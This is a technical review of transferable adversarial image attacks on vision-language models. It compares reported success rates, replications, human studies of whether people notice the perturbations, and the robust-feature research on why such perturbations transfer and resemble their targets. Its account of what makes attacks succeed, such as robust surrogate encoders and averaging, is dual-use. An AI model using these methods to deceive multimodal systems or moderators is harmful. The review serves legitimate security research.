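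The threshold can even change which attack comes first. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack scored 19.1% and M-Attack 17.9% at a threshold of 0.3, but at 0.5 AnyAttack scored 4.6% and M-Attack 6.0%. Comparisons between papers are riskier still. M-Attack-V2's headline results, 37.9% on GPT-5.4 and 60% on GPT-6 Astra, make the newer model look easier to fool only because the first figure uses a threshold of 0.5 and the second 0.3. At 0.3, the rate on GPT-5.4 is 71.6%. Averages, such as 0-Attack's 77.1% on ten frontier models, also depend on which models are included.

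The effect of the judge is less clear. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge for older models and GPT-6.1 Sol for newer ones, so the change of judge could explain part of any difference between the older and newer results. GPT-6.1 Sol is also one of the models under attack. Scoring the same set of answers with both judges would show how much the choice of judge affects the results.

GPT-6 Astra wrote the keywords for the 900 targets added when the test was extended to 1,000 pairs. As a check, its keywords for the original 100 targets were compared with those written by people. The two sets gave the same verdict for 87 to 93% of images, depending on how many keywords had to match, and the overall success rates differed by at most 9 percentage points.

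The prompt seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues asked for one sentence of at most 20 words, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 68.1%, compared with 60.3% in the 2025 tests. A short answer names little beyond the main subject, which may make two descriptions easier to match. But on GPT-5.4, Wang and colleagues' results are almost the same as those of Yuan and colleagues, who set no length limit. Few results in this literature have been confirmed so closely by a second team. M-Attack scored 23.0% and 23.4% in the two papers, FOA-Attack 27.6% and 27.3%, and M-Attack-V2 36.9% and 37.9%.

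### What happens when researchers repeat a test

Zhao and colleagues measured M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-6 Astra at 60% and 68% in two tests with 100 pairs and the standard settings. In a test with 1,000 pairs, it was 53%. Results for the older M-Attack also vary. Its success rate on GPT-6.1 Sol is 40% in one table and 31% in another, although both tables use the same step size.

The standard error falls from about 5 points with 100 pairs to about 1.6 with 1,000, so 53% is the best estimate of the three. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, though, because 13 of the 15 rates for M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on five commercial models were lower with 1,000 pairs. M-Attack's success rate dropped from 88% to 72% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 40% to 26% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The original 100 pairs are probably easier than average, so most of the October figures for the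 newest models are likely to be somewhat high. The ranking of the attacks was more consistent than their rates. On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 led M-Attack by 20 points with 100 pairs and 25 with 1,000.

AnyAttack's results differ much more from one team to the next. With a threshold of 0.5, Jia and colleagues found that it succeeded on 8.2% of images with GPT-4o, while Wang and colleagues found 0.9%. With a threshold of 0.3, Yuan and colleagues measured 9% on GPT-5.4 and 4% on Claude Opus 4.6, while Zhao and colleagues measured 28% on GPT-6 Astra and 31% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. M-Attack did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.4, so AnyAttack's threefold higher rate on GPT-6 Astra is probably due to differences in how the teams ran it.

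The FOA-Attack paper also reports two results for AttackVLM that can hardly describe the same set of altered images. With the LAION-trained encoder, 39.7% of AttackVLM's images passed the 0.5 threshold on GPT-4o, which should mean that the answer had the same main subject as the target. But in a keyword test on 100 images, only 7% of the answers contained any of the target's three keywords.

Reported results differ most for SGHA-Attack, which matches an image to a target text and several generated pictures. Wang and colleagues report that it succeeded on 89 to 96% of images with three open models and transferred to commercial models better than earlier attacks did. When Zhao and colleagues reran it on six commercial models, it succeeded on 1 to 4% of images.

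The rerun departed from the original in several ways:

- It averaged the attack over three CLIP encoders, whereas the official code uses one.
- It used the target photograph as the only reference, because the generated pictures are not public. The official code offers this as a fallback.
- It used a budget of 16 and 300 steps, where the original tests on open models had a budget of only 8.

None of these changes seems large enough to explain the gap. The larger budget should have helped. Zhao and colleagues also ran the attack with a single encoder, and it succeeded on at most 2% of images. The extra references had added at most 11 points in the original tests. A more likely reason is that the published procedure feeds the whole altered image to the encoder at every step, without random crops. AttackVLM does the same and scored 0 to 5% on these six models. This weakness probably didn't show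 in the original tests on open models because the surrogate was close to the victim's own encoder.

In each of these papers, the new attack ranks first on nearly every commercial model. Researchers tune their own method most carefully, so an attack's results in other people's papers are a better guide to its strength. M-Attack, FOA-Attack and M-Attack-V2 are well established by that measure. FRA-Attack and PRAF-Attack are too recent to appear in the October comparison, so their performance on GPT-6 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 is unknown.

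### What a request for a description leaves untested

The success rate does not measure whether a model noticed that something was wrong. The judge is told to give a high score even if one description contains extra information, as long as it does not contradict the other. An answer such as "a plate of spaghetti, though the image looks distorted" could therefore count as a full success, even though it would alert a careful user. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-o3 sometimes made such remarks, including one that an image looked "glitchy", but they do not report how often. A 20-word limit also leaves a model less room for a warning.

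Users also ask about details, such as how many boats are in a harbour. That question prompts the model to look for boats, and some trace of them may survive in the altered image's features. Yuan and colleagues list question answering and multi-turn conversations as gaps in their tests. Cao and colleagues asked specific questions about altered images, but only of open models.

The tests also cover a narrow range of pictures. Most clean images are ordinary photographs, and they are only 224 pixels wide in the tests that state a size. Yuan and colleagues note that FRA-Attack is not designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text. Zhao and colleagues also tested M-Attack-V2 on overhead photographs and chest X-rays. Against Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 73% of the overhead photographs and 83% of the X-rays, compared with 67% of ordinary photographs. They suggest that such images give a model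 fewer familiar cues that compete with the target's content.

All these tests send a model an image and a short, neutral request through an API. A moderation system would instead give the model a list of banned content and ask for a verdict, and a shopping assistant might have a product's name and price to compare with its photograph. This extra text could expose a mismatch with the manipulated image, or the model could rely on the image and ignore the text. The published success rates don't show which is more common.

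## What people see in the altered images

Success rates measure how models describe altered images, but there is much less evidence about what people see in them. That evidence consists mostly of researchers' remarks about a handful of pictures in their own papers, plus two small user studies by the M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 team.

### Looking altered, showing a trace and revealing the target

Suppose three people look at the harbour photograph that a model misidentifies as a plate of spaghetti. The first notices that the sky is oddly grainy and concludes that someone has altered the picture, but can't make out anything in the grain. The second sees pale looping lines across the water, which are a visible trace of the target even if the viewer doesn't recognise them. The third recognises the lines as spaghetti.

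A viewer may think an image looks altered, see a trace of the target in it, or pick the target from a short list, and any of these can happen without the others. Uniform grain makes an image look altered without showing a trace. A trace can pass for part of the scene, like a face in the clouds, so a viewer may see it and still take the photograph as genuine. If the target is spaghetti, someone who would never think of it unprompted might still pick it from a list. We therefore learn little about two of these outcomes by measuring the third, and most of the published evidence concerns only whether an image looks altered.

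### What researchers report seeing

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most specific descriptions of visible traces, comparing its own attack with three others. It reports that AnyAttack and FOA-Attack both left recognisable contours of the fruit from the target image on a photograph of a green leaf. In a separate comparison, it reports word-shaped marks in a sky. Those marks are M-Attack's, because the only other attack in that comparison was the paper's own.

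The fruit is the clearer case because Mei and colleagues trace its contours to the target image. They do not say what the target was for the picture with the sky, so the marks there could be lettering carried over from the target or a texture that happens to look like writing.

Mei and colleagues had an interest in making the other attacks look conspicuous, since they present VEAttack as harder to see. The comparison is also uneven because VEAttack is untargeted. It pushes the image's features away from those of the clean image without aiming at any other picture, so there are no target shapes that could show. It also uses the victim model's own vision encoder, which lets it work with budgets of 2 or 4 levels instead of 16. Its cleaner images are therefore no evidence that a targeted attack on a commercial model could avoid leaving traces.

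They also took two measurements on 500 altered images.

| Average over 500 images | VEAttack | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance from the clean image | 4.39 | 15.34 |
| CLIP similarity to the clean image | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For images 224 pixels wide, these distances correspond to typical changes of about 2.9 and 10.1 levels per pixel value. VEAttack's budget must then have been above 2. Presumably it was 4, and M-Attack had its usual 16, so the gap between the distances mostly reflects the different budgets.

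The lower CLIP similarity means VEAttack moved the features further from the original content while changing the image less. But Mei and colleagues measured the similarity with CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, which VEAttack attacks directly, while M-Attack computes its perturbations on three other encoders. Neither measurement shows whether a person can see fruit or letters in an image.

Other teams also judge their own images favourably. In the M-Attack paper, Li and colleagues call their own changes subtle, but describe rough shapes in the images from SSA-CWA and AnyAttack, and an easily noticed "template-like" disturbance in AnyAttack's. Jia and colleagues then wrote that their FOA-Attack leaves minimal visible artefacts, whereas AnyAttack and M-Attack add more noticeable noise. Two teams with competing attacks, including Jia's, have described M-Attack's images as noisy or distorted.

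Such disagreements are hard to settle from a few pictures that the authors chose themselves. Jia and colleagues are unusually open about this in their 2026 paper on IAU-FOA, the successor to FOA-Attack. They show three image pairs on which their attack preserves the clean image better than five other attacks, and add that they did not assess image quality over the full test set. The judgement on AnyAttack is somewhat firmer, because three competing teams independently found its images conspicuous.

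Some authors also describe target shapes in their own perturbations. Zhao and colleagues observe that M-Attack-V2's successful perturbations show clearer target-related shapes than its failed ones. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which introduced 0-Attack, reports that on three image pairs 0-Attack produces cleaner target-related contours than AnyAttack, M-Attack or FOA-Attack, whose perturbations look more fragmented. Jia and colleagues describe FOA-Attack's perturbations as more structured and closer in content to the target.

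These remarks are stronger evidence than the claims of subtlety, because a visible target shape weakens the case that an attack is imperceptible. But all three teams also have an interest in reporting the structure, since they treat it as a sign that their method captures the target's content, as intended. Zhao and colleagues also rely on example pictures and do not count how many successes and failures show such shapes. They note that the successful cases tend to have neater targets with the subject near the centre. Such targets could be easier for a model to recognise and also leave clearer outlines, even if the outlines did nothing to fool the model.

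Most of these shapes appear in pictures of the perturbation alone, which authors usually amplify. Li and colleagues multiplied theirs by five and raised the sharpness and colour saturation by half. A change of 16 levels then becomes 80, with no photograph underneath to hide it. At its true strength, a fruit outline that is plain in such a picture might disappear among leaves or gravel but still show against a clear sky. The amplified pictures show that the perturbation contains something of the target, but the leaf and the sky that Mei and colleagues described are better evidence of visible traces, because those descriptions were of the altered images themselves.

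*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) presents an attack called VISTA, whose perturbations reportedly concentrate on informative regions such as a parrot's beak and plumage, unlike those of M-Attack and FOA-Attack. Feathers have enough fine detail to hide a good deal of noise, but this comparison again relies on amplified perturbations chosen by the attack's own developers.

### How often people notice an alteration

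Zhao and colleagues ran the only two user studies directly relevant to these attacks. In one, they showed people 50 images in random order, 25 altered by M-Attack-V2 and 25 clean, and asked them to label each as "perturbed" or "clean". They averaged the results over ten groups of participants.

| Share of images labelled correctly | Budget of 16 | Budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 42% | 27.4% |
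| Clean images | 98% | 93.1% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that 58% of the altered images pass a human check at the larger budget of 16, even when people know to look for changes. That is correct for these participants, but the results for clean images suggest that they were very cautious about flagging an image. They flagged only 2% of the clean images, so about 95% of their flags were right. In total they flagged about 11 of the 50 images, although 25 were altered. People more willing to risk a false alarm would have caught more of the altered images.

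Signal detection theory offers a way to separate people's caution from their ability to tell the images apart. It assumes that each image gives the viewer some impression of strangeness, and that the viewer answers "perturbed" when the impression passes a personal threshold. If the impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of image, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

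$$d'=z(H)-z(F).$$

Here H is the share of altered images that people flag, F is the share of clean images they flag, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. At a budget of 16, z(0.42) is −0.20 and z(0.02) is −2.05, so d′ is about 1.9. At a budget of 8, d′ is about 0.9. If people could not tell altered images from clean ones, d′ would be 0.

Participants labeled 70% of the images correctly at a budget of 16 and 60% at a budget of 8. A viewer with the same eyesight but no preference for either answer would label about 82% and 67% correctly. The 82% figure is rough, because the calculation is very sensitive to small changes in a false-alarm rate as low as 2%. Still, M-Attack-V2's images seem considerably easier to tell from clean ones than the 42% detection rate suggests.

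In everyday use, someone scrolling past a photograph has no reason to look for changes and would probably notice fewer of them than people in the study did. This would depend on the setting, and a content moderator might be more alert than a casual user.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), a study from research on image classifiers, used a similar design. Eight people viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. The set contained 50 clean images and 50 from each of four attacks. Of these, P2FA and GI-FGSM change the pixels directly, as M-Attack-V2 does, while DiffAttack uses an image generator. The table compares three of the four attacks with M-Attack-V2, with d′ calculated from the reported rates.

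| Attack | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 88.5% | 8.5% | 2.6 |
| GI-FGSM | 80.8% | 8.5% | 2.2 |
| M-Attack-V2, budget of 16 | 42.0% | 2.0% | 1.9 |
| DiffAttack | 43.0% | 8.5% | 1.2 |
| M-Attack-V2, budget of 8 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.9 |

Once false alarms are taken into account, M-Attack-V2 at the larger budget is closer to GI-FGSM in how noticeable it is, even though its flagging rate is similar to DiffAttack's and far lower than GI-FGSM's. The two studies used different pictures and viewers, so small differences in d′ mean little. One reason to trust the classifier study is that its result was unfavorable to the researchers' own attack. People flagged 81% of the images from that attack, about the same as for GI-FGSM, and the researchers describe the result as only a directional signal.

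*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) measured how well people detect altered images at several budgets. They did poorly at small budgets and much better at large ones, and the authors suggest that a budget of 8 levels may make the changes too easy to notice for the attack to count as successful. In the M-Attack-V2 study, however, people flagged barely a quarter of the images at that budget. The two studies used different attacks, pictures and instructions, so both results may be right.

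### A comparison that ranks the attacks

In their other study, Zhao and colleagues showed ten participants 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a perturbation budget of 16. Although all 40 images were perturbed, they told the participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | Share of its images picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
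| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

Everyone had to pick 20 images out of 40, so the four rates have to average 50%, whether every perturbation is obvious or none is visible. The 30% for M-Attack therefore doesn't measure the chance that a person notices an alteration.

An attack's rate also depends on the attacks shown beside it. If Zhao and colleagues had left out AnyAttack and asked people to pick 15 of the remaining 30 images, the other three rates would have averaged 50% instead of 39%, even though the images were the same. This is why M-Attack-V2 can score 32% here and 42% in the study with clean images.

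The study ranks the attacks, and the gap between AnyAttack and the rest is too large to be chance. It also fits what the competing teams wrote about AnyAttack. The pattern of the changes must matter as well as their size, because SSA-CWA's pixel changes are slightly larger than AnyAttack's, yet people picked its images much less often. Participants may have recognised a texture that recurs across AnyAttack images, as the word "template-like" suggests, or seen shapes from the targets. Zhao and colleagues did not ask them why they chose an image.

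M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 had almost the same results. Zhao and colleagues conclude that M-Attack-V2's larger pixel changes make no difference to human viewers. The result is compatible with that, but with only ten participants and a standard deviation across participants of 8 to 10 points for each attack, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points in either direction.

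The two attacks that people picked least often both come from the laboratory that ran the study. That is no reason to reject the ranking, but a repeat by another team would be useful, especially if it included FOA-Attack, which neither user study tested. The only evidence of how FOA-Attack's images look to people is its developers' claim of minimal artefacts and the fruit contours that a competing team saw on the leaf.

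### Whether people can name the target

No published study seems to have asked people to name the target of an AnyAttack, M-Attack or FOA-Attack image. When papers on these attacks use human raters, they often do so to check the scoring. For VISTA, for example, human evaluation of 300 samples agreed with the language model judge in 93.7% of cases, but this measures agreement on whether the attack worked, not what people could see in the image.

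The closest evidence comes from a psychology paper, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018). Zhou and Firestone, who had no attack of their own to promote, ran eight experiments with five sets of images that fool image classifiers. Some were patterns that look like nonsense but that a classifier labels as a familiar object, and others were ordinary pictures with a perturbation. Participants guessed which label the classifier had given, choosing between that label and plausible alternatives. They chose correctly more often than chance, even for images that earlier researchers had described as totally unrecognisable to people.

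*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reports a subtler effect on people who saw an image only briefly and had to choose between two labels. In the most informative condition, neither label was right. For instance, a person might see a picture of a spider that had been perturbed towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". Participants chose the label that the perturbation targeted more often than the other one. If the perturbation had only degraded the picture, they would have chosen each label about half the time.

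Perturbations computed on a machine can therefore carry information that people respond to. But participants in both studies chose from a list of possible answers, which is much easier than naming the target unaided, as a moderator looking at a suspicious upload would have to do. Suppose people see the altered harbour and must choose between spaghetti, a bicycle, a cat and a clock. If 40% choose spaghetti, that is well above the 25% expected by chance, but perhaps none of them would have thought of spaghetti without the list.

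A classifier attack aims at a category such as "cat", whereas M-Attack aims at one photograph, which may contain several objects and a background. This extra content could give people more to recognise in the perturbation, but it could also overlap and blur, making it harder to recognise.

A fairly simple and direct test would be to show people altered images without mentioning the target, ask what else they can make out, and score their answers against the keywords used for the models. For comparison, some images should have the same perturbation cut into squares and rearranged, which keeps the amount of noise but breaks up large shapes. If people named the target more often when the perturbation was intact, the large shapes would be revealing it. Researchers could also compare images that fooled a commercial model with images that didn't, to test Zhao and colleagues' impression that the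 successful ones show clearer shapes.

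## Why perturbations that transfer tend to look like the target

M-Attack-V2's developers noticed clearer target shapes in the perturbations that fooled commercial models than in those that failed. There is an argument that this is no accident:

1. The attacker cannot see inside the victim model, so a perturbation helps only if it changes features that the victim shares with the surrogates.
2. Some of these shared features are ones that people also use to recognise things, such as the looping shape of spaghetti.
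3. Averaging over several encoders and many crops cancels whatever is peculiar to one encoder or one view.
4. What remains should therefore look like the target.

The argument has a gap because averaging keeps everything the encoders have in common, which may include features that people cannot see. Most of the relevant experiments also date from 2018 to 2023 and used image classifiers, which give each picture one of a fixed set of labels. Tests on vision-language models support only some of the argument's steps.

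### Robust and non-robust features

The usual definitions come from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats (y = 1) from dogs (y = −1). A feature f is any number that one can compute from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if it stays useful under the worst perturbation δ that the budget allows:

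$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying images, but small changes to the pixels can make it misleading. The outline of a cat's ears is probably robust, because changing each pixel by a few levels can't erase it. A faint texture that is slightly more common in photographs of cats may also be useful, but an attacker can easily reverse it.

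*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a toy model to explain why a classifier would rely on something so fragile. Each example has one strong feature, equal to 1 or −1, which matches the label 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, which are random numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly from 0 towards the label. With 10,000 weak features and a shift of 0.03, the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore use the average.

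An attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 reverses that average, making it wrong 99.9% of the time, while the strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.94. A second classifier trained on fresh examples would rely on the same weak features, so the same change would fool it too. In this model, an attack therefore transfers without noticeably changing the one feature that a person might see.

### Transfer depends on what networks share

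Ilyas and colleagues found something similar in real images, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training picture, they chose a new class, perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looked like a frog might now be labeled "truck".

They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs. It classified 63.3% correctly when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as turning every frog into a truck. Guessing would give 10%. The lower figure is more striking, because a network that had learned from the visible shapes would have labelled the test photographs of frogs as trucks. The perturbations must have contained real information about the target class.

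Ilyas and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on the version with the fixed rule. The better a kind of network learned from these pictures, the more often the original perturbations fooled an ordinary network of that kind. This is the expected result if transfer depends on shared features.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and obtained 62.0% and 33.4%. They then made perturbations that fooled one network but not copies of it trained from different random starting points, a method Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019. Networks trained on pictures with these perturbations scored 11.3% and 7.8%, no better than guessing. A perturbation that doesn't transfer even to a near-identical network seems to exploit a quirk of the network it was made for and to carry almost no information about the class.

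These experiments support the claim that transfer needs shared features, but they are also the best evidence that those features need not be visible.

The evidence for commercial models is less direct because outsiders can't compare a secret encoder's features with a surrogate's. They can only see that an attack's success depends heavily on which surrogates it uses. For example, two encoders with 32-pixel patches worked far better on Claude 3.7 than any other pair.

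### Networks whose perturbations people recognise

Adversarial training makes a classifier robust by finding the most damaging perturbation of each training picture and teaching the network to give the right answer anyway. Tsipras and colleagues compared such networks with ordinary ones by changing pictures step by step to push each network towards a wrong answer. The pictures changed using an ordinary network looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those changed using a robust network took on recognisable features of another class and could often pass for members of it.

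Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients, because following the gradient changes the picture in a way that makes sense to people. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's output f(x) with its average over many noisy copies of the picture:

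$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\eta)\big].$$

The noise in the main tests had a standard deviation of about half the full brightness range. When Kaur and colleagues altered pictures using the smoothed network, the results resembled the target class, while those made with the ordinary network again looked like grainy versions of the original. The attack tended to produce one coherent object when there was more noise, and scattered parts of the object over the picture when there was less.

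The visible features may owe more to the smoothed network's training than to averaging, though this still looks like evidence that averaging helps. Unlike the ordinary network, the smoothed one that Kaur and colleagues used had a base network trained on noisy images. Averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step instead of one made the altered images only slightly more developed. However, a 300-step attack averages over a lot of noise even with one copy per step.

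Both studies also allowed much larger changes than attacks on vision-language models do. In the tests by Kaur and colleagues, the changes could reach a typical size of about 26 levels per pixel value in a 224-by-224 picture, compared with about 11 for M-Attack-V2. There was also no cap on any single pixel, so the attack could paint a whole eye or beak at high contrast. The pictures show the direction in which a robust network's gradient points, but not whether a person would notice anything at a budget of 16.

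M-Attack and FOA-Attack use ordinary CLIP encoders. If these behave like ordinary classifiers, the gradient from any one of them should look mostly like noise, so the argument depends on averaging to make the target visible.

### What averaging cancels and what it leaves

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on a large scale. They suspected that perturbations contain recognisable shapes, but that noise hides them and each network supplies only part of the shape. They therefore computed perturbations of the same picture on 270 classifiers, using ten slightly noisy copies for each, and averaged all 2,700:

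$$\bar\delta=\frac{1}{2700}\sum_{a=1}^{270}\;\sum_{b=1}^{10}\delta_a(x+\eta_{ab}),$$

where x is the original picture, η_ab is the noise in copy b for network a, and δ_a is the perturbation that the attack computes on that network.

They did this for 200 photographs from 20 classes and showed people only the averaged perturbations, rescaled to make them easier to see. Twelve people labelled each set of 50, and they named the class of the original photograph correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A classifier not used in the averaging classified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations correctly, but only 5.5% of perturbations from a single network.

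Averaging also made the attack stronger. Four test classifiers recognised 81.8% of the photographs when they were clean, 63.3% with perturbations from one network, and 13.2% with averaged perturbations. Both kinds of perturbation were scaled to about 5 levels per pixel value.

Menn and colleagues then cut the averaged perturbations along the outline of the object and found that most of the effect came from the recognisable region inside it. That part reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, depending on the attack, whereas the part outside left it at 61% to 69%, despite covering a slightly larger area.

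All these figures come from untargeted attacks, though, and people recognised the shape of the original object. An untargeted attack succeeds by hiding that object, so the perturbation for a shark image looks like a shark with its brightness reversed. The experiment shows that averaging can reveal a shape that matters to the attack, but not that the shape comes from the target.

Menn and colleagues give examples of targeted attacks but no recognition test for them. When they pushed an image of a Siamese cat towards "tiger", the cat's fur turned orange and its stripes became stronger. A hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. They deliberately chose similar classes. When the classes are dissimilar, such as a car and a snake, there are many ways to turn one into the other, so different networks add different features, and these tend to cancel when averaged.

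Turning a harbour into spaghetti is more like turning a car into a snake. M-Attack has one advantage here because it targets a particular photograph, which gives all its encoders the same colours and objects to match. But the summary token contains little information about where each object belongs, so different encoders could still push the spaghetti towards different parts of the image.

The number of networks also matters, because if each perturbation is a common pattern plus independent noise, averaging n of them divides the noise by √n. With 270 networks, the noise falls to about 6% of its original size, but with M-Attack's three encoders it falls only to 58%. Taking a new crop at each of 300 steps could reduce noise specific to individual crops by a factor of about 17, but it can't remove a quirk that an encoder has on every crop. Averaging across encoders also can't remove quirks that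 all CLIP encoders share.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* describes a perturbation, computed on ten classifiers with a budget of 32, that made a picture of a cat look more like a dog. The resemblance faded as the number of classifiers fell. The test used only this picture, which the researchers chose because the cat already looked rather like a dog.

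The main experiment in that study is firmer evidence that such perturbations affect people. In it, 38 people saw each picture for 63 to 71 milliseconds. As a control, the researchers flipped some perturbations upside down before adding them, which kept the amount of noise the same. In the test with cats and dogs, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one. The flipped perturbations fooled two test classifiers on fewer than 1.5% of images, so the effect depended on how the perturbation lined up with the picture. Viewers with no time limit generally still saw the original animal.

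### Slightly robust classifiers are better surrogates

If the features that transfer are partly the ones people use, a robust surrogate should produce perturbations that transfer better. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this with targeted attacks on classifiers in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and assigned each a random target class. They then computed perturbations on versions of the ResNet-50 network with different amounts of adversarial training, using 300 steps and the usual budget of 16.

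The strength of the adversarial training is the size of the perturbations the network learned to resist, measured over the whole picture. If spread evenly, a perturbation of size 0.1 changes each pixel value by less than a tenth of a level, and one of size 1 changes it by about two thirds of a level.

| Victim classifier (targeted success) | Ordinary surrogate | Strength 0.1 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
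| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Vision Transformer | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP, patch size 32 | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

CLIP is the most interesting victim here because most attacks on vision-language models use CLIP-family models as surrogates. Attacks made with an ordinary ResNet-50 almost always failed against it, while those made with a slightly robust one succeeded on more than a quarter of images. The victims most unlike the surrogate also did worst against the more robust version. This suggests that models share robust features more widely than fragile ones, and that an attacker who knows nothing about the victim has more reason to use robust features.

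Another experiment by Springer and colleagues is closer to M-Attack because it matched the features of an altered image to those of a target photograph. They combined 990 starting images with ten targets and measured the cosine similarity of the two images' features in each victim. In CLIP, the similarity was 0.53 with an ordinary surrogate, 0.61 at a strength of 1 and 0.57 at a strength of 5. In the Vision Transformer, it rose from 0.07 to 0.20 and then fell to 0.09.

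The fall in transfer at high strengths complicates the argument. Springer and colleagues suspect that a very robust network does not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary victim models rely on, so the attack does not change those features. Perturbations from very robust networks presumably also look most like the target. If so, the most recognisable perturbation is not the one that transfers best, and an effective attack needs a mixture of features that people can and cannot see. The study measured transfer but did not test what people saw.

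### How separate are the invisible features?

The experiment with mislabelled frogs shows that perturbations can carry information that people don't notice, and several replies have disputed what that information is. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical reply, suggests that people may not see sharply enough to detect the features that carry this information, or may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole picture. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes these features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

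Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many of the features that adversarial perturbations change are small parts of things people recognise. For example, a network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose. Strengthening that texture would not make a picture look like a dog, but the texture would still be a real feature of dogs rather than an accident of the dataset.

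To test this, they trained networks on mislabelled pictures like those of Ilyas and colleagues, so that only non-robust features were useful, then tested the networks on pictures rebuilt to contain only the features that a robust network uses. If the two kinds of feature had nothing in common, the networks should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 they scored 21 to 23%, against 10% for guessing. With the fixed rule for choosing labels, which makes visible shapes misleading, they scored only 11 to 14%. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, this stricter test gave 22 to 24%, against 11% for guessing. The two kinds of feature therefore overlap, but many non-robust features may still correspond to nothing people recognise.

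Menn and colleagues offer the related explanation that the mislabelled pictures contained recognisable features of the target class all along. Their results limit how far it helps, because the features became clear only after the researchers averaged thousands of perturbations, and a person looking at a single mislabelled picture of a frog would still see a frog.

Random crops don't separate visible features from invisible ones. Crawford and colleagues computed perturbations on an ordinary classifier with a budget of 16, then randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the altered pictures. The classifier still gave the target label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for perturbations designed not to transfer, where it usually went back to the original label. Cropping is therefore a good way to remove quirks. But the perturbations that survived came from an ordinary network,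 and perturbations from such networks usually look like noise to people. The classifier had also seen the same kinds of crop and recolouring in training, which probably helped these perturbations survive.

### Robust encoders in vision-language models

The closest test on vision-language models comes from Mei and colleagues, who compared an ordinary CLIP encoder with two robust versions of it, TeCoA and FARE, both adversarially trained with a budget of 4. They computed perturbations on each encoder with a budget of 16 and gave the altered images to three models with different vision encoders. The table gives each model's captioning score, which measures agreement with people's captions and can exceed 100. A lower score means a stronger attack.

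| Victim model | Clean images | Perturbed on CLIP | Perturbed on TeCoA | Perturbed on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 96.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 102.7 | 101.4 |

Perturbations from FARE cut MiniGPT-4's score by 91%, while those from ordinary CLIP cut it by 43%. On the other two models, perturbations from ordinary CLIP had little effect, but those from the robust encoders cut scores by a quarter to a third.

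A further test used LLaVA with FARE as its vision encoder and a perturbation budget of 8. Perturbations from ordinary CLIP barely lowered its score, from 102.4 on clean images to 100.4, while perturbations from TeCoA lowered it to 25.1. A robust encoder thus makes a model harder to attack from an ordinary surrogate, but attackers can do better by using a robust encoder as the surrogate.

Mei and colleagues attribute this to how much the perturbations change an encoder's features. A robust encoder hardly responds to small, fine-grained noise, so an attack on it has to find changes that alter its features substantially, and these also disturb ordinary encoders. Their heat maps fit this explanation. Perturbations computed on FARE greatly changed ordinary CLIP's features, while those computed on ordinary CLIP barely changed FARE's.

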